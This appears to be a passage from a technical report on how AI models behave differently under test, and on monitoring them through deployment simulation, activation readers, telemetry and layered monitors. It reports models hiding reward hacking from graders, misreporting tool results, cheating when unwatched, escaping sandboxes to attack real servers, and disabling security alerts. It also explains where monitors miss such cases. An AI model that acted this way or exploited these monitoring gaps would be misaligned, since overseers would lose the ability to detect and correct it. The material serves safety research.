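In the first test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B received 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model clearly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. Yet the share of requests it complied with barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals. The gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of S, the behaviour being measured.

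How well measured rates hold also depends on which contexts are compared. In one study, researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings, and another language model judged the answers. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when the prompt announced a grader. The "real" framing differs from the original wording by 5.8 points but from the "graded" framing by only 1.0. The averages also obscure large effects in individual models. For instance, a "hypothetical situation" framing raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points.

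The results also depended on the scoring method, with significant effects in 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing under a language-model judge, but in only one under a keyword scorer. On harmless prompts with identical wording, scores differed between runs by only 0.14 points on average, so random variation does not explain the larger effects.

In Nayan and colleagues' results, models complied less often on average with harmful requests when told in the prompt that the situation was real. These averages do not support their description of benchmark results as optimistic. But a prompt that includes such a claim may seem artificial, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

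The researchers also changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly, pushing them at three layers along a direction associated with either deployment or evaluation. Pushing towards deployment made the model safer on harmful requests, and pushing towards evaluation made it less safe, with shifts of 7.5 points in the attack success rate. Random directions had no such effect. In this model, evaluation awareness lowered the safety score, the opposite of its effect in o3.

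Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness, including detection from transcripts, detection when format and context are crossed, and probe accuracy. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant. Models better at detecting tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Transcript detection did not correlate significantly with detection when format and context are crossed (−0.18) or with probe accuracy (−0.11). A developer therefore can't use one awareness score to estimate how much a safety result will change in deployment.

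### Simulating a deployment

Instead of correcting a test score for awareness, a developer can start from conversations that are real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
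2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet catalogued.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model X will show behaviour c by replaying conversations from the current model Y's deployment, with X writing the answers. The forecast, r_c(X → Y), is the rate at which graders find c in those answers. The real rate after release is r_c(X). For example, if graders find c in 40 of 200,000 answers, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 responses.

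The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The data came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations for model improvement. It excluded business customers, the API and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates may not apply to those uses.

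Real conversations also gave models fewer signs that they were being tested. The researchers measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. One measure was metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model can do this without concluding that it is in a test.

| Measure | Real deployment | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
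| A separate detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Written reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector often relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. These measures cannot rule out awareness that leaves no trace in the text, and researchers look for that in activations instead.

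### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI already used these as a safety test, and they covered nine categories of disallowed content. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the nine categories and three releases, real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for challenging prompts. Including smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for challenging prompts.

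Extremist content accounts for part of the simulation's advantage. No model gave an extremist answer to the challenging prompts, so that method predicted no change at all three releases and was wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7. Extremist answers were also very rare in practice, at 2.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1, or about four in a sample of 200,000.

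Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting half the real rate is the same size of error whether the behaviour is common or rare. This suggests that the simulation can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. But the correlation would be perfect even if every forecast were exactly a tenth of the real rate.

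A high correlation is also easy to get when some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows some of those rates, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
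| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it predicted a large fall in the rate of fabricated facts, and that rate rose.

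Before they looked at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast p against the real share q with

loss = −[ q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

where a lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). This measure gives most weight to common behaviours. The loss from fabricated facts nearly cancelled the gain from lying about tools, and calculator hacking was the next largest contribution. Leaving out calculator hacking would not reverse the result.

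The simulation predicted rates after release more accurately than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer can sort categories this way only after release, and the sorting favours the simulation because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every category of the first group.

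Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the real rates. The first set did not significantly beat either simpler method. The final comparison with challenging prompts favours the simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected errors in the data after seeing the results and do not treat this test as confirmation.

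A forecast that matches the rate later measured in deployment doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If a grader missed half the fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, and could miss more if that reasoning is less informative in future models.

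### The calculator-hacking error

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automatic search of simulated responses would have discovered it before that release. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose to 3.2 times that level. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have given a closer forecast, though still too low.

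A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer in conversations from its own deployment. Leaving out the label for the category, the total error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [ r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) ]

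In the first ratio on the right, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference points to the environment. The second ratio keeps the model and the simulated environment the same, so a difference there points to the conversations. If the environment halves a measured rate and the older conversations double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct by accident.

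With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment must explain a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated responses with different software from that used in production. They have since fixed this, so later forecasts may be better.

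Even a perfect test environment would leave some error in the predicted rates, because traffic and settings keep changing after release. For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between two successive models. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation. The researchers now think that conversations from the most recent weeks would give better forecasts than a longer history.

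### Rare failures and agents

Replaying conversations can't reliably find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a million simulated conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about three per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations would have about 300 failures. New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to rule out, because someone first has to notice them. Even with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, researchers could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 responses, assuming their search found every kind that appeared at least ten times.

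Evaluators could replay more of the conversations likely to lead to failures, then weight the results to estimate the failure rate in normal use. This would still miss failures that depend on abilities or tools that did not exist when the conversations took place.

Agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The developer often can't rebuild all of these as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent.

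Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To test the simulation, they had GPT-5.4 pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

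This is good evidence that the simulation can fool GPT-5.4. A more capable model may still detect inconsistencies, and a simulation that looks realistic can still produce incorrect rates. The test also used only OpenAI employees' coding sessions for which the researchers had the full state of the code.

Long-running agents have behaved in ways that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures during limited internal use of such a model, and the company paused access in response. OpenAI then built tests from these incidents and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production.

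Outside researchers can run a weaker version of deployment simulation with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. This gives an auditor some basis for comparing chatbots, but the researchers did not test the public-data method on agents.

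### Models that did worse in the test

In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings less often in tests than in real use. This suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look safer.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It compared six models' success in a test with their success in comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in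 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, 61.3% of those where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a malicious instruction could ignore it in order to behave safely.

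These figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, since harder cases may have led to both wrong guesses and failures. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed the instructions. Telling the model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Success rose substantially when the instructions named the correct objective and fell when they named a wrong one.

The experiment is strong evidence that the supposed objective matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the objective explains. If every attempt had succeeded at the 61.3% rate, the overall result would have risen by 15.2 points, less than half the largest gap. The test and production cases also match only roughly, so the test may have contained harder decisions.

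Wrong guesses can distort comparisons between models as well. Suppose two models behave identically in real use and have the success rates above for right and wrong guesses. One guesses the objective correctly 80% of the time and the other 40%:

- first model: 0.8 × 61.3% + 0.2 × 22.8% = 53.6%
- second model: 0.4 × 61.3% + 0.6 × 22.8% = 38.2%

The test would show a safety difference of about 15 points where none exists. In the actual study, however, models with better test scores also tended to behave better in production. The test was therefore somewhat useful for ranking models, even though it poorly estimated how often each would respect a warning. The ranking also needs further checks because the study included only six models.

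### Awareness can change a score in either direction

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes being aware of a test from knowing which behaviour the test rewards. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

They also found that metagaming can accompany both good and bad behaviour. They compared a late stage of o3's training for capabilities with the version OpenAI released. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Neither comparison shows that metagaming caused the behaviour, and metagaming may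 have fallen in the first test only because the model stopped writing such reasoning down.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a clearer case of awareness of being graded making behaviour worse. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when asked in the normal way, but it could be induced to do such things when the prompt said it would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader. Models without this training may not react this way, but the experiment shows that expecting a grade can bring out the behaviour that earlier grading rewarded.

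Models can still behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative test that added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. A safety test that the model recognises as a test could therefore greatly understate how often it cheats.

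Even within one model, the effect of being told about monitoring can depend on the behaviour. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports on a study of ten models that had to follow rules at the expense of values such as sympathy. Telling a model that someone might monitor its answers increased compliance with the rules by an average of about 5 points in some models and 50 in others. About a quarter of the variation in this effect depended on the pairing of model and value.

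The share of tests that a model recognises is not enough to correct its safety score. An evaluator also needs to know how much, and in which direction, recognising a test changes the behaviour being measured. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little indication of the direction or size of the effect.

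That estimate may not hold for the next model version. In peralice's test, the added sentence lowered the cheating rate of the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A developer who applied that 4-point effect to Fable 5.2 would have missed most of the new model's 27-point change.

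## What can be observed directly in a running system?

A new model version can react to tests differently from the last one, so developers also take readings from the system while it runs. Tool results and network logs record what the model did, and they need less interpretation than written reasoning and decoded activations, which are evidence of why it acted.

### When written reasoning reflects the computation

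A model's written reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard for the model to solve without it. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one pass has to write out partial products, and its answer depends on them. But the model may be able to decide to cheat without writing anything down, so the same transcript can omit the motive even if it includes all of the arithmetic.

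OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well a monitor can spot errors and unsafe behaviour in what a model writes and does. The company measures it during training and again before deployment.

One way to test whether a model's text reports the causes of its behaviour is to plant a clue and see whether the model mentions it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the system prompt that implied a reward for even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The added line must have affected the answer, so the model's text omitted a cause of its behaviour.

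With many such questions, a developer can calculate a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = answers that the clue changed and the reasoning mentions / answers that the clue changed

If a clue changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those, the disclosure rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions because the clue had no influence there to disclose. The developer also has to repeat each question, since some answers change by chance. The rate covers only the influences that the developer planted.

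Another test compares how well a model solves problems with and without written reasoning. If it does equally well without it, the model doesn't need the text to reach the answer, and the text may leave out important steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An operator who moves to a newer model and keeps the same monitor may therefore see fewer alarms even if the new model misbehaves just as often.

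Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning reveals cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In September 2026 the company recommended that automated graders not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI also leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. This removes one incentive to hide misconduct, but training still rewards any cheating that the grader misses.

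### Turning activations into text

A probe can look for a state that the reasoning omits, but someone has to choose that state in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes an open-ended description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes an explanation, z, of fewer than 500 tokens.
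2. The reconstructor receives only the text z and turns it back into an activation, AR(z).

The researchers train both to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward when its explanation leads to a smaller error. Without initial training, the verbalizer would write nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation.

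They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on summaries typically gave 0.3–0.4, and the full training raised this to 0.6–0.8. The explanations therefore do not account for 20–40% of the variation.

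This objective does not reward explanations for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the explanations.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

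Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then checked the explanations, and a transcript counted as showing evaluation awareness if at least one referred to a test. The researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

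By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic reports measured awareness of 16% in a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% in real claude.ai conversations.

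The 5% cut-off for noise is rough because it is based on only 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The NLA measure flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result of 6% or 7% could be noise, but the 26% result is well above the range.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read, just as a probe can raise more false alarms on longer texts. If each explanation independently had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the NLA measure would wrongly flag 4.9% of transcripts with 50 explanations each and 9.5% with 100. Sampling can also miss awareness, as in the blackmail scenario, where the NLA measure gave a lower rate than the model's own remarks because 50 random tokens from a long response rarely fell in the short passage where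 the model discussed being tested.

Nobody can check these readings against the model's true state, so the researchers changed the conditions and looked for the expected changes in the readings. When they pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness, the readings rose in all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered them. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. These results support comparing conditions measured in the same way, but not treating a reading of 20% as the share of cases in which the model recognised a test.

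### Invented details and other limits

NLA explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another explanation, of a text about Korean historical records, named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Explanations were more often right about broad themes than about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the explanations became more informative.

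The researchers could identify these errors because they had the original text. They have no such record to check claims about the model's thinking against, so they look for other evidence. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

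They also tested whether the explanations captured information the model was using. In the odd-number experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and converted the original and edited versions back into activations. Adding the difference between these to the model's own activation made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random change did.

The explanations an NLA produces can depend on the choice of layer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the model that graded it. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned this motive. Those from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, automated auditors with NLAs discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3%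 for auditors with other interpretability tools.

An NLA is trained on one layer of one version of a model, so an operator has no reason to assume that it is more likely than a frozen probe to stay valid after an update. Running it also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens of explanation. Covering every token of a 2,000-token response would take hundreds of thousands.

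The Jacobian lens is another way to read activations as words. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, it assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer, based on how activations at that layer affect later output, averaged over about 1,000 prompts. It produces only individual words, so it can't produce a false quotation, but it also can't describe a situation in sentences.

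Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that the interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Tool results and agent telemetry

A model's account of its actions can also be wrong. In another test of Opus 4.6, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Someone who read only the final message would think the tool had returned 491, but the tool's log contained 492.

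Logs record such events directly, but people still have to decide which patterns indicate failure. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared several ways to detect failure using 2,823 agent runs with three scaffolds, three open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main method monitored telemetry, the data an agent produces as it works. This included features of the text at each step, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details such as which tool it called and how long the call took.

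The monitor learns from successful runs to predict the next step. It then adds up how surprising each actual step is:

S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ )

Here z_t is the surprise at step t, on a standard scale, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm sounds when S exceeds 3, and a failure raises z_t to 1.5. S then rises from zero by 1 per step, so the alarm sounds at the fourth step. If the run ends after three steps, the monitor misses the failure.

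Short failures caused this problem on an outside benchmark, AFTraj-2K. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but it detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. In 61% of the failed runs, the agent finished within three steps of the start of the failure.

Dubey also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a labelled set of cases. It caught 55% of the failures, including all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which the agent had absorbed corrupted material. It wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. On the same dataset, the telemetry monitor caught every case of corrupted material, so the two methods missed different kinds of failure.

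An operator who uses the monitor to choose which steps the judge sees loses some of this advantage, because the judge never sees the failures the monitor missed. In Dubey's simulated runs, this arrangement needed only 6% as many judge calls as checking every step, but it kept only 43% of the detections. Those calculations used the judge's measured error rates rather than ideal ones.

The telemetry monitor's performance depended heavily on the deployment configuration. When trained on Qwen2.5-7B runs, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama-3.1-8B, even though the tasks and tools were the same, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. When Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

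### Checks that need no calibration

Some failures can be found without learning what a normal run looks like. One of Dubey's checks recalculates a total from the tool results the agent received and compares it with the total the agent reported. A coverage check confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

The table compares these checks with the telemetry monitor at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

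| Result | Totals check | Totals and coverage checks | Telemetry monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures at the lower temperature, so the results at that temperature are probably too favourable. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in ten healthy runs. With only ten healthy runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate is 26%.

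The checks transferred well because they compare two records from the same run. Rounding the model's weights or changing its writing style does not alter the rule that the reported total must match the tool results. But the rule depends on the task, and many tasks have no total to recalculate and no fixed list of required calls.

Even a correct log may not reveal errors in information from outside the system. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, every later calculation can be consistent with it, so finding the error requires another source for the price. Simple checks can, however, catch failures that leave an obvious gap. In 30 runs without planted failures, seven agents stopped without completing the task, and a five-line program that looked for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven.

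### Measuring the configuration itself

An indicator can also mislead because the operator is wrong about the configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

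Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The misconfiguration still affects how to interpret the behaviour, because attack commands that a test may have requested inside a sealed simulation harm real people on an open network. A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning and the system prompt could therefore treat a real attack as an authorised exercise.

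The system prompt described the configuration the testers intended, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. A network test is closer to a direct reading. Before a run, the operator can try to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. During the run, network logs can show whether any traffic leaves the sandbox.

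The test also has to cover unusual routes. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A test that only tried to open a web page could have missed this route. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape its research environments.

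The monitoring system is part of the configuration too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications as well, and disabled security alerts. An absence of alerts can therefore mean that nothing went wrong or that the alarm no longer works. An operator can tell which by sending a harmless test event through the alert channel and checking whether an alert arrives.

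Logs need similar protection, because an agent with permission to edit them could change the evidence. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where neither an agent nor a careless engineer can alter them. The operator also has to test whether each tool call reaches the log, because write-once storage protects only the events that the software recorded.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

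Each kind of reading misses something, so developers combine them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four layers. Like the probe cascades tested on Gemini, the system uses more computing on cases that seem more serious.

| Layer | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes on activations | Flags possible misconduct and accepts many false alarms |
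| 1 | A language model that reads recent messages, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of tests |
| 2 | An investigative agent with access to the wider history | Reconstructs events and can run code in isolation |
| 3 | Network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | Compares the transcript with outside evidence and decides whether to alert a person |

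The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring examines every token the model generates. Major reinforcement learning runs and employees' use of Codex go straight to the language-model reviewer, and only sensitive workloads reach the final layer. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

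External customers have a different version. NDTV Profit reports that their flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system can pause the conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. The same probe score can therefore lead to different responses in different deployments. Outside reviews have found that monitoring coverage varied with configuration too.

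OpenAI strengthened the system after an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal security test escaped their sandbox and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the tests where the incident began. Better probes would not have helped unless the monitoring had also covered those tests.

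OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours later. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident before it improved the system, so the replay did not test the system on an unfamiliar attack.

The DNS escape in September provides stronger evidence because it happened during live monitoring. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its major reinforcement learning runs while it strengthened containment. But a successful detection doesn't show how many similar cases the monitors missed.

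Layers can also lose real cases. Suppose the probes flag 90% of real cases, the reviewer confirms 80% of those, and the investigator confirms 90% of the remainder. The whole sequence then detects

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 64.8%

Other kinds of monitoring can catch some of what probes miss. For example, an unexpected network connection could trigger an investigation even when the probes find nothing unusual.

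### Estimating what the monitors miss

OpenAI sends the language-model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. In the example, this would raise overall detection only from 64.8% to about 65.2%. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss, including kinds of misconduct that were not in their training data.

Suppose the probes leave 100,000 conversations unflagged, and reviewers examine a random 5,000 of them and find two real cases. The estimated number of real cases among the unflagged conversations is

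2 / 0.05 = 40

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on two cases. If such cases are rare and independent, the number in a sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution. Finding two gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.22 for the expected number in a sample of this size. Multiplying by 20 gives a range of roughly 5 to 144 missed cases.

This range makes recall uncertain too. If the probes had flagged 60 other real cases, the estimate of 40 missed cases would give a recall of 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. Recall would be 92% with 5 missed cases and 29% with 144. If reviewers had found no real cases in the sample, the 95% upper confidence bound would still be about 60 real cases among the 100,000.

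The calculation assumes the reviewers make no mistakes. A language model with the error rates Dubey measured would find only 55% of the real cases in the sample and wrongly flag about 260 of the 5,000 conversations. Later layers or people would have to remove those false alarms. If the reviewer missed half the real cases, the estimate of 40 would be half the true expected number. Developers therefore need to test the reviewer on known cases, such as recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

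Real cases may also occur in clusters. One agent could repeat the same misconduct in 30 connected conversations, and a random sample might contain several of them or none. The uncertainty is then larger than the Poisson calculation gives. Sampling whole agent runs would handle this better than treating each conversation as independent.

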